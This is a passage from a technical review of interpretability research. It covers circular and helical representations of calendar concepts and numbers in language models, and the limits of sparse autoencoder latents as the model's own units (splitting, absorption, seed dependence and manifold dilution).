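To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They varied the starting point and the duration, and counted the correct answers:

| Model | Weekdays (49 prompts) | Months (144 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

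Random guessing would get 7 weekdays and 12 months right, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the task. Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays, 13 are one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong months are one month too early. Noise in the angle would push answers in both directions, so these errors look more like the result of counting the starting day as day one.

The researchers then changed the starting day inside Mistral and Llama. They reduced the activations at that day's token to five principal components and fitted a circular probe, a linear map that sends the components for day number α to the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)). To make the model treat Monday as Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and set everything outside the probe's plane to its average over all prompts. Unlike in ordinary patching, the edited activations for different days then differ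 only in their position on the circle.

They measured the effect as the logit of the original answer minus that of the new answer. Logits are the scores from which a model computes the probabilities of the next token, so a negative difference means that the new answer is now more likely than the original. In early layers, the intervention worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. It usually worked better than swapping all five principal components, but that comparison favours the circle, because the swap may have left traces of the original day elsewhere in the activation. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last token.

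At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference was −2.58, or odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer. With the plane from the researchers' SAE clusters instead, the difference was −2.01, or about 7 to 1. The SAE plane carried over better to other layers. At layer 6 it gave −2.32, whereas the ordinary circular probe from layer 8 had almost no effect there (0.03). The clustering evidently found a plane that stays relevant across layers.

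In another experiment, the researchers moved the activation to points across the plane at layer 5, at 100 angles and radii from 0 to 2, and recorded the model's preferred answer for each. They conclude that Mistral reads the starting day from the angle. The results are also compatible with a lookup table, so they do not show that the model calculates by rotating the angle. If later layers contained seven detectors, each measuring the projection onto one day's direction, the angle alone would still determine which detector responded most strongly.

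More recent work on a related model suggests that the model may not simply rotate the weekday circle. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes a general-purpose addition module, found by Feucht and colleagues in Llama 3.1 8B, that works on circular representations of numbers. Feucht and colleagues say the model uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. If that is right, the model may use the weekday circle to represent the question and the answer, but do the calculation on circles for numbers.

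The answer does seem to have its own circle. Engels and colleagues could not see it in the leading principal components at the last token of the prompt. After they subtracted everything that the starting day and the duration could explain separately, the remainder at layer 25 of Mistral formed a clear circle ordered by the answer.

Each task uses only seven or twelve separate points. To test whether the circle is continuous, the researchers gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next one. The model can therefore place a time between two days, although the plots do not show whether it uses these intermediate positions.

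### Numbers on a helix

Numbers combine a line with several circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers between 0 and 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the problems correctly. In GPT-J, the activations for numbers showed a roughly straight trend with size and waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100 and combined all of these in a "generalized helix":

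helix(a) = C·[a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The list contains nine functions of the number a, and the matrix C, fitted by regression, maps them into activation space. With a single period, the curve would be an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. The actual curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, and its 100 points span at most eight dimensions because sin(2πa/2) is zero for every whole number a.

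Circles are useful for addition because adding numbers corresponds to adding angles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, or 72 after subtracting a full turn. That is the angle of 2, the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add this way, using the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer.

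To test the helix, they ran the model with a different first number and then replaced the activation at that number's token with the point for a on the fitted curve. The first column of numbers shows how much replacing the whole activation raised the logit of the correct answer. The others show what share of that effect the helix and three alternatives achieved, each at its best layer:

| Task | Whole activation (logits) | Helix | Circles without the line | Principal components | Polynomial |
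|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix does better than the same number of principal components, even though those components capture the most variance possible for that number of dimensions. The polynomial is also a smooth curve but has less than half the effect, so the periodic parts evidently matter. Leaving out the line reduces the effect only slightly, since the circle with period 100 already gives each number its own position.

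The helix does worse than principal components on division, multiplication and the equation, which suggests that the models also represent numbers in other ways. But two controls support its role in addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, and removing the helix's dimensions harmed addition about as much as removing the entire activation.

The Clock algorithm itself is less certain. A model could combine the angles with the identity

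cos(a + b) = cos(a)·cos(b) − sin(a)·sin(b)

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this step in any of the models. Small networks can also add on circles by a different method, known as the Pizza algorithm. A competing account by Nikankin and colleagues describes arithmetic in language models as a collection of heuristics in individual neurons. The interventions therefore support the claim that the models add using periodic representations of numbers better than the claim that they rotate them.

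### Counting characters in a line

Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* is the most complete account so far of a model computing with a curve. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, infer the limit from earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit. In one example, the line has 42 characters and the limit is 50, which leaves room for "tin" but not "aluminum".

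A linear probe predicts the character count from the activation after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, so one direction seems to be enough for reading the count. If counts are evenly spread from 1 to 150, that R² still implies a typical error of about five characters. A set of 150 classifiers, one for each count, also had a typical error of five, so the extra directions evidently do little to make a probe more accurate.

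Yet the average activations for the 150 counts form a twisting curve rather than a line, and the researchers needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance. Removing these dimensions greatly changed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers also replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count. Changing only these six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

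The same activations can also be described using the ten discrete features mentioned earlier. Each feature is active over a range of counts, for example from 35 to 55 or from 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the counts increase. In this account, the model decides whether to break the line through a chain of features. Features for the current position and the line width activate features for the number of characters left, which combine with features for the planned next word to activate a feature that predicts a line break.

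In the other account, the model compares a curve for the character count with a curve for the line width. An attention head attends to an earlier token when a vector computed from the current token has a large dot product with one computed from the earlier token. Before the head transforms them, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and they match best when count and width are equal. The head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width is.

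The curve explains this step much more simply, because a single rotation covers every width. An explanation using features would need a separate interaction for each combination of ranges, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". But the features were better for discovering the mechanism. The researchers made little progress when they first tried patching and probing without features, because they were training probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They also had to know which variable to plot before they could draw the curve, which is easy for a character count and much harder for a concept such as emotion.

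A single such head cannot measure the remaining space on its own. One of them, for example, would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Together, several heads with different offsets produce a curve in two dimensions that distinguishes all the relevant values. Near the end of the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word occupy almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. Such a boundary predicted real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. In these subspaces the curves bend only moderately, probably because the model has to distinguish about 15 values instead of 150.

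### Why bend a quantity with one coordinate?

The study gives two reasons why a straight line would work badly for the model. One is that rotating a line would not help the model detect when two numbers match. If the model represented count i and width k by their positions on two lines, the dot product would be a multiple of i·k, which keeps growing as either number increases and has no peak where they match.

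The other reason is resolution, since neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to stand out from noise. Placing 150 counts on a ray would require some very long vectors. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard length before processing them, and after rescaling, the points on a straight line span an angle of at most 180 degrees. A good representation therefore has to keep nearby values similar and distant ones distinguishable without needing very long vectors.

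Extra dimensions make this easier. Take the twelve months on a circle of radius 1, where neighbouring months are 0.52 apart. Now add two coordinates that go around twice as fast, and shrink everything to keep the length at 1:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ)/√2

Neighbouring months are now 0.80 apart. In exchange, opposite months move closer, from 2.00 to 1.41, but are still easy to tell apart. Cosine similarity now drops to −0.56 at about 104 degrees and then rises to 0 on the opposite side of the year, instead of falling steadily with distance. Claude's representations of character counts show a similar rebound, which the Anthropic researchers call "ringing". They reproduced it in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others.

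A model cannot freely add dimensions to one concept's representation, because it uses the same limited space to represent other concepts. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of nearly perpendicular features that fit in d dimensions grows exponentially with d, but in their construction the exponent shrinks with the square of the number of dimensions per feature. A curve in six dimensions is a compromise between a line, which separates the counts poorly, and 150 perpendicular directions, which would use far too many dimensions.

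Modell and colleagues ask what distances on such a curve mean. They assume that each value z of a concept has its own unit vector φ(z), which changes continuously with z. They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between them, so that it equals g(d²) for some function g that starts at 1 and falls. For two unit vectors, this gives

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)·d²

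A short step of size d in the concept thus becomes a step of length √(−2g′(0))·d in activation space. Adding up many short steps gives

length along the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × distance in the concept

The conversion factor is the same everywhere, however the curve bends, and is about 1.58 per radian for the months with the two extra coordinates. Straight-line distances can be misleading. In the same example, January is 1.73 from May but only 1.41 from July in a straight line, while the distance along the curve correctly shows that May is closer.

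The evidence for this theory is encouraging but not conclusive. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lie along the curve in almost perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99), but recent years are further apart. Modell and colleagues got a much better fit (a correlation of 0.99) by measuring each year as log(2019 − year), since GPT-2 came out in 2019. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. They tried the logarithm after equal spacing had failed, so the result shows that a simple scale fits the data but doesn't show that the theory predicted it.

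For calendar dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, distances around an ordinary circular calendar fitted well, with a correlation of 0.97. The evidence for colours was weaker. Modell and colleagues also re-examined the weekday and month circles from Mistral and found that both curve through a third dimension, which does not appear in two-dimensional plots.

### Circles from word statistics

A circle can also arise for reasons that have nothing to do with computation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the interval between them. They call this translation symmetry. Early word-embedding models such as word2vec learn only from how often pairs of words occur together. In effect, they build a matrix with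 the entries

M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i·P_j))

Here P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P_i·P_j is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. The models represent each word by its entries in the leading eigenvectors of M (an eigenvector is a vector that M only stretches or shrinks).

If M_ij depends only on the interval between two months, it can be written as C(i − j), with the same value in both directions and December next to January. Multiplying M by a wave that fits a whole number of times into the year then returns the same wave, multiplied by a constant:

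Σ_j C(i − j)·cos(kj) = λ_k·cos(ki)

The same is true of sine waves, so the eigenvectors are pairs of sines and cosines. The slowest pair places the months on a circle, and the faster pairs add ripples. In Wikipedia, the values of M fall roughly exponentially with the interval. For many evenly spaced points, the variance of the n-th pair is then proportional to

1/(1 + (πnσ)²)

where σ measures how slowly the values fall, in units of half a year. With σ = 1, for example, the second pair has 27% of the variance of the first, and the third has 12%. This explains why a plot of the first two components shows a smooth circle while a plot of three shows ripples.

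Historical years do not wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve, like the horseshoes discussed earlier. A linear probe can still read the year from such a curve because a sum of enough waves of different frequencies approximates a straight line. Places need a surface because they have two coordinates. When Karkada and colleagues analysed the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components varied slowly across the map in word embeddings, text embeddings and a language model. This is expected if states appear together more often the closer they are.

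When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the statistics, 1,000-dimensional word embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which has other meanings). This happens because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more often with December, and "beach" with August. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but adding number words was not.

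The proofs apply only to word embeddings. Representations in language models form similar shapes, but they also depend on context. If a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer. Co-occurrence statistics alone do not explain this change.

### Could the curve be a by-product?

Word2vec represents the months in a circle, even though it does no calendar arithmetic. A language model could also learn circles from text statistics and never use them. GPT-2 may be an example, since it has the circles but fails the calendar tasks. Interventions provide the best evidence that some models do use these shapes. Mistral changes its answer when researchers move the activation on the weekday circle, and GPT-J fails at addition when they remove the helix. Text statistics may therefore explain how a circle arises even in a model that uses it.

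These results show that the models use the information in certain dimensions. They are weaker evidence that the shape matters, because a lookup table could use the same plane. The character-counting study gives stronger evidence, because the researchers found the rotation in the attention head's weights. But it covers only one model and one task, which even very small language models can learn.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested the objection on a larger scale. They examined two-digit addition and multiplication in the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark, always at the last token before the answer. For each combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing, they asked four questions:

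- Can a probe read the concept?
- Do the activations form a particular shape?
- Does the shape belong to this concept or to a related one?
- Does the model's output depend on the dimensions that the shape occupies?

The third question matters because arithmetic concepts determine one another. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit may be detecting the 21 instead. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of related concepts from the activations and fitted the shapes again. They counted a shape as "owned" if its advantage over a smooth cubic curve grew, and "inherited" otherwise.

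Probes could read 89% of the concepts from unaltered activations. In all 338 cases with strong evidence for one exact shape, that shape was either a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, or a torus, which combines two circles into a doughnut-shaped surface. But of the 1,330 cases judged for ownership, only 253 (19%) were owned, and 46 passed all four tests.

The figure of 46 understates how useful the curves are. The ownership rule is strict, and a representation that is simply the sum of its related concepts fails it automatically. None of the 217 shapes for answer digits and carries counted as owned, as one would expect of quantities that follow from others. Inherited shapes also affected the output about as often as owned ones (42% and 41% of cases), so a shape can be a by-product of a related concept and still influence the answer.

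The objection is more plausible for the remaining cases, more than half of the total, where removing the shape's dimensions had too little effect to pass the test. Some of these cases probably failed because of where the researchers intervened. In GPT-J, for example, attention brings the numbers to the last token mostly in layers 9 to 14, so intervening on that token at layer 4 could hardly change the answer.

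On average, removing all the directions the probe found lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points. Removing only the directions that the shape occupies, at most five, lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much, so a small part of the probe's subspace accounts for most of the effect. But Kumar and colleagues replaced everything in those dimensions at once and never moved an activation along the curve. Their results therefore cannot show that the models depend on the curve itself.

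## Are the single features found by sparse autoencoders the model's own units?

Sparse autoencoders describe an activation as a sum of a few latents, and many researchers hope that these latents are the concepts a model works with. Training does not guarantee this, because it only optimizes the autoencoder to reconstruct activations accurately from few active latents, and quite different sets of latents may do that equally well.

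### What a unit would have to be

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A complete set covers everything the model represents, and atomic units do not divide into smaller ones. Uniqueness means there is only one such set, so a second attempt should find the same units.

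These conditions concern the dictionary, so a latent could meet all of them even if later layers never used it. But a failure is informative, because researchers can't use reconstruction accuracy to choose between two dictionaries with different latents. A similar doubt arises when a dimension count changes after a researcher rewrites a network without changing its outputs.

### Small dictionaries leave things out

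Leask and colleagues test completeness by "stitching" SAEs of different sizes. An SAE's output is a sum with one contribution per latent, so they can add the contribution of a latent from a larger SAE to the output of a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the sum now includes it twice. In that case, the new latent should replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

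They applied this to eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and to two SAEs for the larger Gemma 2 2B. Trying every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by cosine similarity. In GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent of the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE had a mean squared error of 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 on the rest, so it failed to capture something in those inputs. Leask and colleagues moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding the latents that had no close counterpart and then swapping in the others. Both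 kinds of change reduced the error on average.

### Large dictionaries merge things

A larger dictionary creates a different problem. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions. An SAE with six latents can learn one for each direction. On an activation that contains "blue" and "square" at strength 1, the sparsity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. An SAE with nine latents can instead learn one for each combination of colour and shape. The latent for "blue square" points halfway between the two directions and needs a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41 to rebuild the same activation. This lowers the penalty by 29% without improving the reconstruction.

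To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It represented each of the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE with about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. For example, it decomposed the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

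Most of these decompositions make sense. When Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the active meta-latents, it picked the matching latent out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest may contain whatever distinguishes Einstein from other German-speaking physicists. A model could also have a separate Einstein direction that overlaps with "scientist" because the two concepts are related. The experiment therefore shows that many latents share parts, but not that the model assembles Einstein from them. It also shows that dictionary size influences whether Einstein appears as one latent or several, so finding either version is weak evidence that it is the model's own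 unit.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is a milder effect of dictionary size. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, it was replaced by separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Splitting does little harm if the finer latents together cover everything the broad one did.

Absorption is worse, because the broad latent remains but fails to activate on some of the text it should cover. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a latent for mathematics that stays inactive on algebra because a latent for algebra is active instead. The reason is the same as for the blue square. If the algebra latent's direction already includes the part that all mathematics shares, activating the general latent as well would only raise the penalty. Anyone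 who used the general latent to find mathematical text would miss the algebra.

Tian and colleagues measured how often latents have gaps of any kind. They showed a language model texts that activate a latent, asked it to write similar ones, and checked whether the latent responded to them. In an SAE with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents they tested scored very well for interpretability. Of these, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it, so the failures were not caused by poor imitations.

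Only 6% of the interpretable latents had serious gaps. But Tian and colleagues had to discard 79% of the latents at this size, mostly because they activated too rarely or did not respond to shortened excerpts of the texts that had activated them, so the figure for the whole dictionary could be quite different. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider in all seven types of SAE they compared.

### Training the same SAE twice

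Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the same latents recur across training runs. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which determines the initial weights. Because latents have no natural order, the researchers paired them across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one matching. They did this once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

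SAEs trained with different random seeds shared 42% of their latents in the small model Pythia 160M, where each SAE had 32,768 latents, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where each had 131,000. Among nine such SAEs in Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the other eight. The exact cut-off for counting two latents as shared matters little, because most pairs were either very similar or almost unrelated.

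The latents that do not recur are less interpretable on average, but some are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its behaviour well (a score of 0.87 out of 1), although its best match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses concepts that another run would find.

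Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest latents for each activation. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with the ordinary penalty had found that more than 90% of latents recur in GPT-2.

This stability doesn't prove that the latents are the model's own units, because a penalty that favours a "blue square" latent will favour one in every run. Small dictionaries are also more stable partly because they contain fewer latents, and stitching shows that what they leave out can matter.

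### An evaluation of more than 600 dictionaries

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, proposed a common standard for all such tests. They ask whether a dictionary forms an "atomic interpretable unit basis", in which latents and concepts correspond one to one. They derive five criteria from this: every concept has a latent, no concept has more than one, no latent covers several concepts, no latent is permanently inactive, and only a few latents are active at once.

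Their main innovation is to check whether the most important latents meet these criteria as well as the rest. They define the dominance of latent i on an input x as its share of the total activation:

ρᵢ(x) = |zᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |zⱼ(x)|

The dictionaries in the study had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, but the ten most frequently active ones typically accounted for 7.8% of the total activation. A problem with those ten would barely change an average over all latents.

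To test whether a latent stands for one concept, Zhang and Wang had a language model describe it from examples. In a separate call, they gave a model only the description and three new texts, and had it rank the texts by how strongly they activate the latent. The ranking was correct 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the others, compared with 17% for random guessing.

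Zhang and Wang stress this gap, which is statistically solid but small. Two of the seven SAE types, Gated and JumpReLU, did not show it. The descriptions failed to predict the order in over a third of cases, whether or not the latents were dominant, which seems more important than the gap.

The evidence for redundancy is stronger. The most dominant quarter of latents had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per latent as the average, counting two latents as near-duplicates if their decoder directions have a cosine above 0.7. Some of these pairs show what Zhang and Wang call feature sharding, in which several latents write almost the same direction but respond in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven tokens in common. When Zhang and Wang added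 each direction to prompts where both latents were inactive, the effects on the output were nearly the same (cosine 0.94).

In 21.5% of near-duplicate pairs, the two latents respond at largely separate positions, as one would expect from sharding. In another 15.3%, one latent's positions lie mostly within the other's, which is compatible with absorption. These figures do not measure the latents' effects on the output.

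To check for a one-to-one correspondence between features and concepts under this framework, a researcher first has to choose a list of concepts at some level of detail. The evaluation can show how well a dictionary fits that level, but even with more data it can't show whether the model itself represents "Einstein" as one unit or as a combination of "scientist" and "German".

### Capture, shattering and dilution

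Bhalla and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for several of these failures. If a concept lies on a manifold, an SAE can only represent it with a group of latents, and there are three ways for the group to do so:

| | What the latents do | Size of the group | Which latents are active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | A fixed group spans the flat space around the manifold | About the spanning dimension | All of them, everywhere on the manifold |
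| Shattering | Each latent covers its own patch | Grows with the size of the manifold | Almost none |
| Dilution | Several overlapping latents cover each patch | Far above the spanning dimension, often by a factor of ten | Some pairs but not others |

Formally, an SAE captures a manifold at precision ε if there is one group S, no larger than the spanning dimension k, for which

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)·Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold

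where the sum runs only over the latents in S. For a weekday circle, capture would mean that two latents act as coordinates in the plane. Shattering would mean one latent per day. A diluted dictionary might contain a Monday latent, a weekend latent and a few that respond to overlapping runs of days.

All three can reconstruct the circle accurately, but the sparsity penalty favours many latents over a few, as it did for the circles that Engels and colleagues found. For a circle of radius 1 with latents along both halves of two perpendicular axes, the penalty at angle θ is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 4/π ≈ 1.27 around the circle. With many latents pointing at different parts of the circle, the penalty falls to almost 1.

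### When capture is possible

Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem about when a dictionary allows capture. Let μ be the largest cosine, ignoring signs, between any two directions in the dictionary. Suppose the following is true:

- The manifold lies in a flat space of k dimensions.
- Exactly k latents have directions that span this space.
- μ < 1/(2k − 1).
- The reconstruction error on the manifold is at most λ.

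An idealised method for choosing active latents then captures the manifold with an error proportional to λ.

The proof compares two ways of writing the same point. One uses only the k latents in the right group, and the other is the code that produced the reconstruction. Their outputs differ by at most λ. Known results on sparse codes then limit the total strength of all latents outside the group to a constant times

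λ / (1 − (2k − 1)·μ)

If that strength is small, leaving those latents out does little damage, so the group alone is enough. The guarantee weakens as μ approaches 1/(2k − 1).

The condition quickly becomes stricter as a manifold needs more dimensions. A manifold in a plane needs μ below 1/3, so all directions in the dictionary must be at least 70.5 degrees apart. The character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which needs six dimensions, would require μ below 1/11. Because μ is a maximum over the entire dictionary, one pair of near-duplicates with a cosine of 0.7 removes the guarantee for every manifold that needs more than one dimension, though the dictionary may still capture such manifolds.

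Another difficulty is that the activation strengths in an ordinary SAE can't be negative, so two latents can reach only a wedge of their plane. Covering a full circle around the origin takes at least three latents. Among any three directions in a plane, at least two have a cosine between them of at least 0.5 in absolute value, which breaks the condition. The idealised method avoids this problem because it allows negative strengths. A real SAE avoids it only if the circle lies far enough from the origin for the SAE's latents to surround the circle.

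### A test with 48 known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues studied what trained SAEs do by using artificial data built from known manifolds. They made six variants of each of eight shapes (circles, spheres, doughnut-shaped tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments) and placed the resulting 48 manifolds at random angles in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active for each data point.

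How the SAEs represented manifolds depended on the number of active latents. With very few, the SAEs used the same latents for unrelated manifolds. With a moderate number, compact groups of latents spanned individual manifolds. With many, several redundant latents responded to every point.

Bhalla and colleagues report that capture works best at about four active latents, while the groups are easiest to tell apart at about 8 to 16. The shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average, so one would expect four of them together to need about ten latents, which fits the second range better.

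The test is also easier in one respect than a test on a language model, because the data did not need superposition. The 48 manifolds together span 126 dimensions, and 128 were available. An SAE that fails to capture manifolds here is very unlikely to capture them in a more crowded space, but success here would not guarantee success there.

### Five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B

For a realistic test, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared standard, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of activations, JumpReLU ignores activations below a learned threshold, and Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The manifolds came from texts about subjects such as colours, temperatures, ages, weekdays and years.

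For each manifold, Bhalla and colleagues picked the most useful latents one at a time and measured how much of the variance the selected latents could explain together. If the SAEs had captured the manifolds, the explained variance would have levelled off once the number of latents reached the manifold's spanning dimension. It kept rising well beyond that point, on average over manifolds and SAE types. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

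Dilution is visible in plots of a single latent's strength against the year, which resemble the tuning curves neuroscientists use for neurons. In most of the SAEs, some latents became active every ten years, tracking the last digit, while others tracked the decade. A researcher who looked at one of the last-digit latents might correctly label it "years ending in 3", but the label would not show that the latent is one of many that together describe a smooth curve.

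On the weekday manifold, individual latents specialised in individual days. The borders between their regions depended on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle and standard SAEs divided it by straight cuts, so at least the borders reflect the SAE rather than the model.

### Finding the groups again

If the meaningful object is a group of latents, researchers need a way to find such groups. Clustering latents by the cosine of their decoder directions worked for the weekday circles, but there is good reason to expect it to fail elsewhere, because latents that capture a manifold may be almost perpendicular, and latents for distant parts of it may point in opposite directions. On the ideal weekday circle, the Monday and Thursday directions have a cosine of −0.90.

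Bhalla and colleagues look at which latents are active together instead. They record only whether each latent is active (sᵢ = 1) or not (sᵢ = −1), and fit an Ising model, which physicists originally developed for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ·sᵢ·sⱼ + Σ hᵢ·sᵢ )

The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j, given the states of all the others. If two latents are active together only because each tends to be active with a third, their coupling is zero even though they are correlated.

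The signs of the couplings also indicate how an SAE represents a manifold. They are mostly positive under capture, because all the latents are active together, and mostly negative under shattering, because when one latent is active the others are not. Under dilution, they are mixed. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign.

One test compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the three concepts most clearly. Decoder cosine and the ordinary correlation of activation strengths failed to separate them. This is a very small test, and the success of the simpler measure suggests that measuring which latents are active together matters more than using the Ising model.

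When applied to a whole BatchTopK dictionary, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a group nobody had been looking for that tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of analysis a workaround, because diluted manifolds have no clean groups and they found dilution in practice.

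### Which failures geometry explains

The geometric account explains feature splitting well when the concept is continuous. Years have no natural number of pieces, so a larger dictionary can always divide them more finely. The account also gives a reason for seed dependence, since two SAEs can divide the same curve at different places without either being wrong. Bhalla and colleagues support this by comparing different types of SAE. Single latents matched poorly across types, but the positions that the latents jointly assigned to points on a given manifold agreed closely. However, they chose the manifolds in advance, and neither they nor Paulo and Belrose measure how many of the latents that fail to recur belong to a manifold.

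Other failures can occur without curved representations. The "blue square" latent arises from two separate concepts, each with its own direction, because merging them lowers the penalty. The same is true of "mathematics" and "algebra". The "make sure" latent may be missing because the dictionary was too small. Even when every concept is a ray, training can end in different solutions because the SAE objective has many local optima. Paulo and Belrose explain their results this way. Sharding is nearly the opposite of tiling a curve, because sharded latents share one direction but respond in different contexts, whereas tiles point in different directions.

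So even a dictionary that handled manifolds perfectly might still merge, absorb and omit concepts.

### Useful without being unique

Few critics conclude that researchers should abandon SAEs. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a practical way of dividing up activation space. A latent for Supreme Court citations can still help someone search legal texts, even if another training run would not find it.

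Researchers have disagreed more about how useful latents are for steering. In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark in which researchers steer a model towards a concept while it responds to ordinary instructions. A language model judges whether the answer is fluent, follows the instruction and includes the concept. SAE latents did worse than simple baselines, and prompting worked best.

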